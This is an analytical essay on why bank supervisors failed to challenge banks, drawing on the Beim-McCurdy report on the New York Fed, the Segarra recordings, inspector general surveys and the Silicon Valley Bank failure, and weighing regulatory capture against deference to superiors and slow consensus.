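
The risk teams and relationship teams did not get on well. Risk teams told Beim and McCurdy that relationship teams became "gatekeepers at their banks" and tried to control access. Other examiners complained that relationship managers were too deferential to bank management. A relationship manager could have good reasons to control access, since a bank that gets five overlapping requests in a week is likely to answer them badly. But this control also let the relationship manager, who had the most to lose from a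 quarrel with the bank, decide whether a more sceptical colleague could get access to it.

This is the closest the report comes to comparing supervisors who had more contact with a bank with those who had less. The complaints fit the closeness explanation, but they come from one side of an internal rivalry. The specialists might have been harsher because they saw more clearly, or because they understood less about the bank and did not have to keep working with it. Nobody gave both groups the same evidence and compared their conclusions.

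By 2008 the New York Fed was already trying a mixed arrangement. According to the Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2008), two new specialist teams, one for structured finance and one for the risk that trading partners would default, placed examiners on several of the bank teams but had them report directly to the risk side. Working on a bank team gives a specialist faster information, and because the risk side judges the specialist's work, a relationship manager who dislikes a finding has less power to stop it. The arrangement would not help if the specialist's own superiors were weakening the findings.

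### The stress tests of 2009

Beim and McCurdy also looked for supervision that had gone well, and their main example was the stress tests of early 2009. Supervisors asked the 19 largest US bank holding companies to estimate their losses and income under the same economic scenarios, including an unusually deep recession. Teams from several agencies then challenged the estimates and compared them across banks. In May the Federal Reserve published the results for each bank, and ten banks had to add a total of about $75 billion in capital.

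The tests were a large horizontal review, an examination of one issue across several firms at once. An examiner who knows only one bank has to judge its loss estimate largely by the bank's own data and assumptions. With 19 estimates, the examiner can ask why one bank expects to lose half as much as another on similar mortgages. The bank then has to explain the difference, and the examiner doesn't have to rely on personal opinion to challenge the bank's experts.

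The tests also removed some of the pressures inside the New York Fed. Supervisors had to produce a figure by a deadline, so they could not finish with just another presentation. Their leaders had asked for bad news, which made it much safer to deliver. Officials also intended to publish the results, so an estimate that was too lenient could embarrass the supervisors as well as the bank.

Not every horizontal review will be this effective. The crisis had already made it respectable to think large banks might be short of capital. The government had also promised to supply capital to banks that could not raise it privately, so supervisors could publish a bad result without necessarily causing a collapse. A similar exercise in 2006 would have had neither advantage, and cautious managers might have tested the banks against a much milder recession.

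### Hiring people who disagree

For everyday supervision, Beim and McCurdy mostly recommended changing who the New York Fed hired and what it rewarded. They said it should recruit expert examiners who would ask difficult questions, even at the risk of hiring some "disruptive personalities". Managers should assess staff each year on their "willingness to speak up" and their "willingness to contradict me". They also wanted the New York Fed's leaders to explain the change themselves and make sure everyone kept to it.

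These recommendations follow from the interviews and mainly address deference to superiors. A good annual review might offset some of the blame for a false alarm. But the manager who writes the review is often the person the examiner contradicted, so the new categories could reward polite disagreement on small matters while examiners continue to defer on larger ones.

Hiring experts creates its own problem, because many people who understand large banks learned about them by working at one. They might know exactly where a bank hides its problems but also find its habits normal. About 70% of the supervision staff whom the New York Fed hired in 2009 were experienced industry professionals. In the Federal Reserve's *2009 New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009), officials welcomed this experience but warned that such people could take time to develop a supervisor's perspective.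 They thought the problem was probably worse in New York because several key officers and managers also lacked a supervisory background.

### What two dozen interviews can establish

The report's secrecy is a good reason to take it seriously. The interviewees were describing their own institution's failures to people who had promised not to publish them, and senior staff had little to gain by calling their organisation timid. Many interviewees also talked about fear, even though the official subject was systemic risk. It seems very likely that the New York Fed had a problem with candour.

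It is much less clear how far the problem caused the supervisory failure. The team interviewed people in 2009, after it was known which warnings had been right, and people remember a concern they failed to press before a disaster far better than the many concerns that came to nothing. Most interviewees were closer in rank to the superiors whom juniors feared than to the juniors themselves, so they may have known about pressure on junior examiners only second-hand. Senior people can also find it comfortable to blame the culture, because that spreads responsibility over the whole organisation.

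Beim and McCurdy also had no comparison group of supervisors who worked off-site. If off-site supervisors were just as timid, closeness to the banks explains little. Almost nobody outside the New York Fed foresaw the crisis either, as Beim later acknowledged, and some experts blame weak rules more than the people who applied them. The interviews support the claim that deference made supervisors slower and softer, but they don't show whether braver supervisors would have prevented much of the damage.

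### What the operations review found

At the end of 2009, officials from the Board of Governors and eight regional Reserve Banks carried out a second investigation, which relied less on memory because they examined the New York Fed's files as well as interviewing its staff. Their instructions included much of what Beim and McCurdy had examined. They were to look for evidence that supervisors challenged banks before weaknesses became serious, and to find out whether supervisors tested a bank's improvements or took management's word for them. They also had to check whether anyone had recorded the reason when a criticism in an examiner's working papers did not reach the bank.

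The Federal Reserve's *Operations Review Report* (2009) mainly concluded that the New York Fed had managed the crisis superbly by putting off important parts of its supervision of individual banks. The reviewers thought it had generally met its responsibilities, and they praised its ability to gather information quickly across many firms. But they also listed projects that had drawn staff away from ordinary supervision, which might catch the next problem at a single bank. Those projects included the stress tests, the greatest success in Beim and McCurdy's report.

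Some of the weaknesses the reviewers found were older than the crisis, so crisis work cannot explain them all. The reviewers noted that monthly reports on large banks mostly recounted events and financial results, without assessing what these meant for a bank's rating. The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2005) had already criticised the monthly reports for not consistently explaining how new issues should change the plan for supervising a bank. Officials in Washington had also criticised the New York Fed for lateness every year from 2005 to 2008.

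In the most worrying example, supervisors had not reviewed a large institution's risk management function for several years. They had recently rated its internal audit satisfactory without asking what the auditors should have done about outsized risk-taking and poor risk management in some of its businesses. The New York Fed's approach depended on the quality of banks' controls, so the supervisors had failed to check what they were relying on. The reviewers did not say whether the team trusted the bank too much, lacked time or did the job badly.

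The files also allow a rough comparison that Beim and McCurdy could not make. The New York Fed assigned dedicated teams to large banks, but it sent examiners to small community banks for periodic examinations. The Federal Reserve reviewers found similar weaknesses in both kinds of work:

| Weakness | Large banks with dedicated teams | Small community banks |
|---|---|---|
| Acting late | Ratings usually changed once a year, in some cases despite signs of deterioration | Some examination reports went out six months or more after the work began |
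| Relying on someone else's word | Supervisors closed some issues after management responded, with no record of testing the fix | Staff kept no record of how they had assessed state examiners' findings |
| Poor records of judgment | Monthly reports gave facts but little evaluation | Staff needed to record more clearly why they dropped or downgraded issues |

The similarities suggest that supervisors can act late or keep poor records without years of daily contact with a bank. But the reviewers gave examples, not rates, so these weaknesses may still have been more common or more serious at large banks. Accepting a bank's assurance that it has fixed a problem fits the closeness explanation better than accepting a state examiner's findings does. Even in that case, a missing record of a test does not prove that nobody tested the fix.

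The New York Fed's handling of applications from banks, for example to join the Federal Reserve System or to start a new activity, went wrong in another way. The applications staff, who belonged to the legal department, and the supervisors each thought the other group was looking for problems in the proposals, so problems could be missed even if no one was afraid or captured. The New York Fed approved two banks for membership without examining them first, although both showed signs of weakness. By the time of the review, both were in less-than-satisfactory condition.

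A shortage of staff is another rival explanation. The reviewers repeated a finding from 2005 that the large-bank teams seemed to have too few people to keep up continuous supervision. But they thought it too simple to call the New York Fed understaffed, because its leaders had been moving people between urgent jobs. The supervision group expected to grow by nearly 24% between the end of 2007 and the end of 2010. More staff would probably help with late reports, but not with findings that had to satisfy several layers of managers.

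Citigroup is the strongest evidence against the view that long familiarity was the main problem. In June 2009 it held $1.85 trillion of the $1.93 trillion in assets at New York-area bank holding companies that supervisors rated less than satisfactory. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) quoted a closing report from the 2009 review that called the supervision of Citigroup "less-than-effective", even though the dedicated team was well qualified. According to the Federal Reserve, the 2005 reviewers had worried that the large-bank teams had too few people and that their members had not been there long enough, and the staffing problem was particularly severe on the Citigroup team. They feared this would make supervisors slow to recognise new dangers. The New York Fed added staff in later years, but officials in Washington still thought the teams' resources were inadequate in 2006 and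 2007. If the Citigroup team's weakness was that its members knew too little about the bank, rotating them more often would have made it worse.

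## Did examiners speak up more freely after the reforms?

By 2014 the New York Fed had changed which staff it placed at the largest banks and who made the final decisions about those banks. William Dudley, still its president, described the changes at a Senate hearing on regulatory capture that November. He said the New York Fed had carried out the vast majority of Beim and McCurdy's recommendations, according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015).

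It is harder to tell whether examiners spoke more freely after the reforms, because nobody had surveyed them about this beforehand. When the Federal Reserve's inspector general did so in 2015, just over half of the staff who supervised large banks said they were comfortable sharing their views with management at their own regional Reserve Bank.

### What the New York Fed changed

The New York Fed made several changes to reduce deference to banks. It moved some of its most senior people into front-line jobs so that the front line included people with enough standing to challenge a bank's executives. It hired more specialists, and its supervision staff grew from 520 to 700. Examiners still had to move to another bank after three to five years, and teams now spent more time at headquarters and less at the bank.

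To reduce deference to superiors, managers began to consider in annual reviews whether examiners spoke up. In his written statement, Dudley described this as judging their "willingness to share insights". Beim and McCurdy had wanted managers to reward "willingness to contradict me", which is much more demanding, because an examiner can share insights without telling a manager that a decision is wrong.

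The largest change moved power away from the New York Fed. A committee of officials from several Reserve Banks and the Board of Governors took over the most important decisions about the largest firms, and the New York Fed supplied only three of its 16 members. Dudley argued that this protected against capture because no single person or Reserve Bank could decide an important matter alone. Beim told the same hearing that he did not find this especially effective, because he thought the Federal Reserve needed more independent thinkers rather than more vetting. Both views have some merit. A committee can overrule a New York manager who has grown too close to a bank, but only if it hears about the problem, and each extra layer of review gives someone another chance to play it down.

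### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She was a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, making sure banks follow the rules, and she seemed to be the kind of outspoken expert that Beim and McCurdy had recommended. According to ProPublica's investigation, which PropertyCasualty360 republished, she reported both to her own specialist managers and to Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman. Silva had helped Beim with his inquiry but had never been an examiner before he took the job.

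Segarra concluded that Goldman had no policy for handling conflicts of interest. The week before she lost her job, her boss spent about 40 minutes trying to persuade her to change this conclusion. She refused, saying that professionally she could not agree, but she offered to go through her evidence with more senior people and said she would accept it if they overruled her after she had submitted her findings.

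The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months. She sued, alleging that it had retaliated against her for standing by the finding. The New York Fed replied that it had fired her entirely because of her performance, and some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. In 2014 a judge threw out the case because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, without deciding whether her allegation was true. A federal appeals court upheld that ruling, according to *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees’ Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general that describes the case without naming her.

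Dudley told the Senate that Goldman did have a policy, that senior supervisors beyond New York agreed, and that Silva had wanted Segarra to examine whether the policy was any good. A manager could reasonably want that, because if a supervisor tells a bank it has no policy and the bank produces one, the supervisor looks foolish and the real weakness may be overlooked. But "no policy" is a more serious criticism than "a poor policy", so Silva could also have been trying to soften the finding.

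Neither court decided which it was. Segarra was willing to let her superiors overrule her on the record, but her boss still pressed her to change her conclusion. If she had given in, someone reading the file later might never have learned that she, the team's compliance specialist, disagreed.

### What the recordings add

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In September 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings. Much of the published material concerns a January 2012 deal between Goldman and Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank.

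European regulators were requiring banks to hold more capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. Santander transferred some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would return them after a few years. This reduced the capital Santander needed and helped it announce that it had met the requirement six months early. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million. He thought the deal was "legal but shady" and told his team he wanted to keep Goldman nervous.

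The team's questions led to very little. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was for Goldman's benefit and did not require it to seek approval, and the examiners moved on. Later they discussed sending a letter that would express concern without requiring Goldman to do anything. Segarra suggested that Goldman might have skipped some checks against money laundering, which could have justified a stronger response, but the group ignored her.

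One examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from telling examiners about such deals. This is a clear example of a supervisor going easy on a company to keep getting information from it. Shared identity seems to explain less, at least in Silva's case. He told the team how disappointed he had been when Goldman's executives hesitated to help rescue the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. He also said that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in", because the lawyer did not want the Fed to claim powers it lacked.

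At the hearing Dudley defended the handling of the deal. The New York Fed's lawyers had found it legal, Spain's central bank had not objected, and the banks had disclosed it publicly. Supervisors had decided that it did not seriously threaten Goldman, and had made Goldman tell Santander that the New York Fed had not approved it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone had warned the European regulator whose requirement the deal helped Santander meet, and Dudley did not know.

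He also complained that the public had heard about ten minutes out of 46 hours. He was right that Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to publish, so the recordings cannot show how often such things happened. Their advantage over the 2009 interviews is that they captured people making decisions before they knew how things would turn out, and only Segarra knew that anyone would listen.

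### Was capture the right word?

The day before the hearing, the Federal Reserve said it would review its supervision of the largest firms. It also asked the inspector general to examine whether officials knew about "divergent views among an examination team", Treasury & Risk (2014) reported.

Dudley called capture a serious risk but said that his staff acted in the public interest. He asked senators to judge the New York Fed by the condition of the banks, which held far more capital than in 2009. This is a poor measure of whether examiners speak up, because new capital rules and stress tests could have strengthened the banks even if examiners had stayed timid. Warren asked him to let Beim return, interview staff and publish a report on what had changed. Dudley said he would think about it, and Beim said he would be delighted to do it.

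Beim distinguished two forms of regulatory capture. In the strong form, regulation gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors. In the weak form, companies dislike the regulation but the regulator does not enforce it strictly. His 2009 inquiry had found a great deal of the weak form, and he thought the recordings and other recent stories, including those about JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses, suggested that too little had changed. He blamed supervisors' wish to get on with their bosses, their hope of a job at a bank, and their reliance on bankers to explain the banks' data. He said a supervisor who confronts bankers usually gets the facts but nothing more.

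Robert Hockett, a law professor at Cornell, worked part-time at the New York Fed in 2011 and 2012. He met no pressure to conform, and colleagues encouraged his unorthodox ideas even when banks hated them. But he was a visiting academic in the legal department and never examined a bank. Friends at the New York Fed and the Board had told him stories much like Segarra's, and he urged the senators to find and question those people. His evidence is second-hand, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, since his own experience had been good.

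Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that capture happened and found it unsurprising. Regulators need to understand banks and banks need to understand regulation, so people will move between them. He wanted simpler rules, and he wanted Congress to take supervision away from the Federal Reserve. He also asked whether a regulator should be able to forbid something that the rules allow. The New York Fed's restraint over the Santander deal, which looked timid to Beim, could also have been respect for the limits of an official's power. This is a stronger argument against banning the deal than against sending a blunt letter, which the New York Fed could have done without stopping the deal.

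The choice of word affects the remedy. Beim mainly proposed barring regulators from joining any bank for three years after they leave. Silva had gone to GE Capital, a finance company, in 2013, and Beim doubted that anyone in Silva's position could ignore the prospect of such a job. Michel replied that people who could not leave might lose any reason to work hard. Either way, a three-year ban would not help when a general counsel thinks the law gives supervisors no power to act.

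### What staff told the inspector general

In the summer of 2015, the inspector general's reviewers surveyed all 1,029 people who supervised large financial institutions at ten Reserve Banks, and 737 replied. The reviewers also interviewed more than 240 employees and visited four Reserve Banks, including New York.

About 72% of respondents agreed that it was safe to speak up at their Reserve Bank. That is better than the 60% which the survey company reported as a norm across industries. People were much less comfortable when the question mentioned particular listeners. About 84% were comfortable expressing criticism to their own manager in private, but far fewer were comfortable with anyone higher. The survey asked each person to choose the biggest obstacle to sharing views:

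| Biggest obstacle | With managers at the Reserve Bank | With decision-makers across the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None, comfortable sharing views | 54.1% | 43.1% |
| Might not look like a team player | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Must first be completely confident | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Nobody would act on it | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| Fear of retaliation | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 3.4% | 9.2% |

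Fear kept people quiet, but so did the belief that speaking up was pointless, especially when the listeners were far away. The demand for complete confidence may be the most worrying reason for anyone who wants early warnings. Managers told the reviewers that employees should do their homework before raising a concern. That is sensible advice for a meeting with a bank's chief executive, but within a team it can keep a half-formed suspicion hidden for months.

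The Federal Reserve OIG traced the silence to five causes. Three appear in the table: fear of retaliation in performance reviews, a sense of futility and the need for certainty. The other two were that managers did not ask for views often enough and that staff had weak relationships with senior decision-makers. The survey results support Beim's doubts about the new committee. Among teams supervising the largest firms, 36% thought the committee adequately considered staff views. Among teams for somewhat smaller banks, 59% said this of their own equivalent group, but they may have rated it more favorably because it only gave advice and could not overrule them.

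The survey provides little evidence about how close examiners were to banks. Its list of obstacles did not include wanting to stay on good terms with the bank. A high score is also compatible with cultural capture, because an examiner who had come to see everything as the bank did would have no awkward opinions to suppress and could truthfully tick "comfortable".

Comparisons between offices also suggest that working near Wall Street was not the main reason for silence. In New York, 67% felt safe speaking up, against about 75% at the other nine Reserve Banks combined. But Boston and Atlanta scored lower than New York across the survey as a whole, and Atlanta supervised none of the largest firms. Staff in the Board's own supervision division in Washington, who did not work inside banks, scored below the 60% industry norm on a similar question in both 2014 and 2016. In one survey of that division,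 fewer than half of its policy unit thought senior leaders acted in line with the organisation's values, according to HuffPost's *Federal Reserve Employees Afraid To Speak Put Financial System At Risk*.

The Federal Reserve's own review was more positive. American Banker's *Fed Announces Supervision Changes Following Internal Probe* describes it as a yearlong investigation that led to significant changes in the supervision of the largest firms. According to the blog beSpacific, 95% of the staff interviewed felt empowered to raise differing opinions, although there was no formal process for doing so. The difference between 95% and 54% partly reflects different questions and respondents, and may also reflect who was asking. Someone afraid to disagree with management is unlikely to admit it in an interview for management's own review, and would find it easier to admit on an anonymous form.

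### Two teams in New York

Teams at the same Reserve Bank could differ sharply. On one New York team, people praised leaders who asked for opinions before giving their own and who treated specialists as full members. Everyone sat in an open office, where it was easy to talk to a manager.

A second team had the lowest average score of the 32 teams large enough to compare. Only three of its six respondents felt safe speaking up, and one thought management highly valued their opinions. The reviewers' interviews with 18 current and former members, four of whom brought lawyers, are better evidence. More than a quarter said they kept quiet, or had done so in the past, because they feared retaliation from the team's managers. Members also said leaders restricted their access to the bank's management. Two thought finding weaknesses would interfere with their leaders' efforts to build a relationship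 with the bank.

In explanation, one leader described an employee who went to a meeting so badly prepared that the bank had to explain far too much. Another said that recruits from industry tended at first to raise trivial issues and had to learn how to present them. The inspector general could not establish who was right. These complaints closely resemble specialists' complaints about relationship managers in 2009, which suggests that placing specialists on the bank teams had not ended the earlier dispute.

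New York also had more trouble than other offices with trust inside teams, partly because people kept moving. One team had four leaders between 2013 and 2015. At other offices, staff who had worked together longer were generally more willing to speak up. Regular rotation may therefore have a drawback that its supporters overlook. It stops examiners from getting too comfortable with a bank, but it also breaks up the relationships that help them tell a colleague or boss something unwelcome.

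Pressure on examiners did not always favour banks. Interviewees described two examinations in which team leaders made clear that examiners needed to detect problems. Before work on one of them began, the coordinator specified how serious the problems should be. A supervisor who finds problems because a superior demands them has also lost independent judgment, even though nobody would call this industry capture.

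### Disagreements that never reached the top

Senior officials generally said they received the information they needed. But they could not easily tell what was missing, because the forms that teams sent them had no place for a dissenting view. In one case, team members argued for lowering part of a bank's rating, but their leader left it unchanged. The committee would have seen no sign of the disagreement.

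As a remedy, Cleveland, Richmond and San Francisco had the examiner record how serious an issue seemed, and the person in charge then record whether they agreed and why. A manager can still soften a finding under this system, but must give a reason that the whole team can read. The records would also let an outsider count how often findings became milder as they moved up the hierarchy.

The inspector general made eleven recommendations, including telling senior committees about close decisions, giving dissenters a way to reach those committees, asking staff to help assess their team leaders, and sharing good practices among Reserve Banks. The Board's head of supervision agreed with all eleven and described work already under way, such as staff surveys and plans for a formal dissent channel.

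That agreement committed the Federal Reserve to fairly little. Seven of the eleven recommendations begin with the word "Encourage", and officials can encourage managers to listen even if no manager does. Many of the promised improvements were still only planned when the review came out in November 2016. The inspector general said it would follow up, and its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2017) listed the review among the highlights of its work. Even if the Federal Reserve carried out every recommendation, that would show only that it had changed its procedures. The reviewers said they generally could not assess how much the unshared views would have mattered.

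### What GAO looked for

GAO asked whether regulators had policies to protect examiners from capture. For its 2017 review of the Federal Reserve, GAO set out factors that can raise the risk of capture and strategies that can reduce it. It also examined ethics rules and counted examination staff with active conflicts of interest. The main gap was that the Board had not finished its framework for managing risks across the organisation. GAO warned that this might limit the Board's ability to deal with capture among supervisors of the largest firms.

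A missing framework is a real weakness, but it is only indirect evidence of whether examiners will challenge a bank. A regulator could have an excellent framework and timid examiners, or the reverse. In its 2019 review of the Comptroller's office, GAO criticized unrecorded deliberations and deleted drafts, which bear more directly on individual decisions.

Another 2019 review suggests that regulators would have struggled to show whether their findings had become tougher. GAO found limitations in their data on supervisory concerns and incomplete procedures for escalating those concerns. The FDIC rejected one recommendation and accepted another, while the Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed. Even with good data, a rise in findings after 2010 might mean that examiners had become braver or that the rules had become stricter, and a fall might simply mean that the banks had improved.

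### The plan to move examiners out of banks

In 2013, foreign supervisors advised the Comptroller's office on how it oversaw large banks. The office then planned a more drastic change, moving its resident examiners out of the banks' buildings, but later dropped the plan.

If the move had been gradual, some examiners would have worked inside banks for a year or two while others did the same job from a government office, and the office could have compared the two groups' findings. But the move might not have changed much, since examiners would still have dealt with the same bankers by telephone.

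## Was closeness to blame when supervisors failed to act on Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion. Its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, but they had underrated the danger that brought the bank down and were slow to act on the problems they did identify. The records show that supervisors accepted the bank's view several times, but contain little evidence that long familiarity caused this. There is better evidence that supervisors were waiting for more proof, or for other officials to agree, and that they expected their superiors to say no.

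### What supervisors knew, and when

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. By the end of 2022, 94% of the bank's deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose.

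The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (the San Francisco Fed) supervised SVB together with a California state regulator. The dates below come from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review and from the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), an investigation the law requires after a costly bank failure. Ratings run from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient).

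| Date | What supervisors found or learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits came mainly from investment firms and could leave at short notice | Issued a finding, but rated liquidity 1 |
| February 2021 | Serious weaknesses in technology controls | Told the bank to expect an enforcement action, then dropped it |
| May 2021 | Growth was outpacing risk management | Rated the bank 2 overall and its liquidity 1 |
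| November 2021 | Basic flaws in planning for a loss of deposits | Issued six findings, but postponed new ratings |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| July 2022 | The bank fell short in its own liquidity test | Issued no finding |
| August 2022 | Governance was still deficient | Cut the overall rating to 3 and planned an informal enforcement agreement |
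| November 2022 | The bank's interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| March 2023 | Depositors fled | Closed the bank, with the agreement still in draft |

Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, so they were willing to criticise the bank in writing. But at least a dozen of the 31 open findings concerned computer systems, data or cyber security, and only one was directly about interest-rate risk. Six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to find cash when depositors wanted it. In those six, supervisors criticised how the bank managed liquidity risk but still believed it had enough cash.

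On 1 December 2022 the team told senior officials in a memo that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. Yet when the Federal Reserve's group for large banks discussed SVB in January, it noted that the liquidity rating might go up or down, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

### Were SVB's supervisors embedded?

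The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) were only partly embedded. Until mid-2021, a lead supervisor and three or four colleagues monitored the bank. They met its managers regularly and read its internal reports, and other examiners joined them for periodic examinations. In 2020 the Federal Reserve paused on-site work at banks of this size because of the pandemic and cancelled five planned examinations of SVB.

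A much larger team then took over, with 15 full-time staff by December 2022. This team was closer to what people usually mean by embedding, because it worked on one company and had standing access to it. But the San Francisco Fed chose the team's leader only in June 2021 and was still adding key members in August 2022, so the team had not known the bank for long. The reviews describe its contact with SVB mostly as meetings, reports and examinations, rather than a permanent presence in the building.

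The newcomers were tougher than the people they replaced, as the closeness explanation predicts. In its first liquidity examination, the new team found basic flaws in practices that the old team had called strong a few months earlier. But the newcomers also had specialists and far more time, so the old team could easily have missed the flaws without being friendly with anyone at the bank. Under the Federal Reserve's model for planning examinations, the recommended time for SVB in 2019 was 4,870 hours, including only 50 for liquidity. Supervisors spent 7,919 hours on the bank that year and 24,719 in 2022.

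### Deference to the bank

Supervisors did accept some weak explanations. From July 2022 a rule required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and the bank's own test showed it did not. Managers called the gap an "operational" shortfall, because the bank owned plenty of securities but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly. Supervisors described it the same way. By the end of August the gap was about $18 billion.

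In October the bank changed the assumptions in its test, which cut the modelled need for cash by about $13 billion but did not change the actual supply. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it the following year. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. Supervisors could have cited this as a violation, but chose not to because the bank was looking for a replacement.

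Closeness does not explain these examples of deference very well. Supervisors consulted staff at the Board of Governors in Washington before deciding not to cite SVB for lacking a risk officer. In August 2022 the Board's staff and the San Francisco Fed's leaders also agreed that SVB's safety did not seem to be under threat. These officials did not deal with the bank every day, yet they made the same mistake as the people who did. A more likely cause is that SVB was still profitable and held many government-backed securities, which examiners took as a sign of safety.

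### Waiting for proof and agreement

The new supervisory team also deferred to the previous one. By November 2021 it had seen enough to consider lowering SVB's governance rating, but the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory in May. Officials postponed the ratings by six months to gather more evidence, and the bank did not receive them until August 2022. Staff told the Federal Reserve's inspector general that they had felt they needed more evidence to overturn such a recent rating. The inspector general thought the supervisors should have gone ahead with the downgrades.

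The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe the supervisory approach as "too deliberative", with staff continuing to collect evidence "in a consensus-driven environment". For example, the San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and the California regulator all helped draft the enforcement agreement, and they also waited to see whether further examinations would add anything. Nearly seven months after the downgrade, they had not finished it. This delay is consistent with GAO's 2024 criticism that the Federal Reserve's escalation procedures were unclear, and fixed deadlines are one possible remedy. But even with a clear procedure, the team would still have had to judge how much evidence was enough.

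The need for consensus had also slowed the New York Fed before 2008, and some of the reforms that followed increased it. Michael Hsu led the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks and later ran the Comptroller's office. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he recalls that before the crisis each bank's team had a lot of autonomy, and that many teams believed their own bank was above average. This is a small piece of evidence that closeness affects judgment. Regulators responded with committees and standard procedures, which made teams more consistent but slower and less autonomous. Hsu does not apply this to SVB, but the bank's ratings did go through one of these system-wide groups, so reforms meant to stop teams from being lenient with their own banks may have contributed to the leniency toward SVB.

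Thin staffing made the delays worse. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3%. In March 2021, the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people to supervise SVB, and officials in Washington deferred half of them to the next year's budget. But a staff shortage explains shallow and late examinations better than it explains why officials who already had six serious liquidity findings decided to wait.

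### Signals from the top

Staff repeatedly told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that expectations had changed in the years before the failure. They felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising banks. No formal policy required this, but staff inferred it from internal discussions and from how others behaved.

The abandoned enforcement action of 2021 is the most specific evidence. According to the Federal Reserve, staff dropped it because they felt that policymakers at the time would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve OIG gives a slightly different account. It says the enforcement agreement would have needed legal review in Washington, and officials there and in San Francisco decided to monitor the bank's progress instead. Both could be true, but they differ on whether staff gave up before anyone refused or their superiors took part in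 the decision.

The San Francisco Fed's relationship with the Federal Reserve Board in Washington may have added to the pressure. Board staff helped supervise SVB and also graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision, and the reviewers thought this might lead local staff to defer to Board staff. For 2022, Board staff graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong".

There are reasons to be cautious about blaming the leadership. KQED reported that Michael Barr, who led the review, had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the looser rules of 2019. Barr therefore had some interest in finding fault with the earlier policy. Supervisors also remained slow after Barr took over in July 2022. A post by bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the review's most interesting conclusions "also the most nebulous". Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute,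 a trade group for large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the Federal Reserve had misdiagnosed the problem. Newell said supervisors had focused on processes and neglected material risks.

Newell is largely right about what supervisors concentrated on, since they made only one finding on interest rates. But that does not rule out pressure from above. Staff who expect to need overwhelming proof may well choose to criticise a missing procedure, which is easy to document, rather than argue that a profitable bank is in danger.

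### Did the rules fail the supervisors?

Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina argue in *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (2025) that regulation failed both the bank and the people supervising it. The facts give that view a good deal of support. All but the largest banks could leave losses on their bonds out of their regulatory capital until they sold the bonds. Daniel Tarullo notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that SVB reported about $15 billion in equity at the end of 2022, but would have reported about minus $3 billion with its bonds at market prices. A supervisor who called the bank insolvent would have contradicted official figures that put its capital well above the required minimum.

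But weak rules cannot be the whole explanation. SVB was apparently breaking two rules that did apply to it, the requirements for 30-day liquidity and a chief risk officer, and supervisors enforced neither. The Federal Reserve concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it.

The same argument applies to the 2008 crisis. Tarullo recalls a fair degree of consensus that inadequate and outdated rules were the main cause, along with the banks' own failures, although poor supervision played a part. If so, the deference that Beim and McCurdy found at the New York Fed explains less of the damage than critics of supervision often assume, because a braver examiner would often have had to ask a bank to hold more capital than the rules required.

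This is only partly reassuring for AI, where supervisors would have far fewer detailed rules to fall back on.

### How a supervisor can fall silent without being captured

Tarullo is a Harvard law professor who oversaw bank regulation as a Federal Reserve governor until 2017. He thinks supervision is usually fairly effective but will keep failing from time to time, mostly for reasons other than capture.

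He starts from the purpose of supervision. Nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure the way a regulator can measure a factory's pollution. Rules therefore control substitutes, such as capital, and a bank can obey them while defeating their purpose. For example, an early international rule required no capital against credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered many lines that lasted just under a year. Supervisors are there to spot such workarounds, which takes inside access and judgment.

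Tarullo accepts that some supervisors go easy on a bank because they want a job there or have come to think like bankers. But he doubts that this explains the general pattern, because banks have good reason to hire rigorous people and supervisors know that an inspector general may criticise them publicly if the bank fails. These points answer the argument about jobs better than the argument about thinking like bankers, which he hardly tests.

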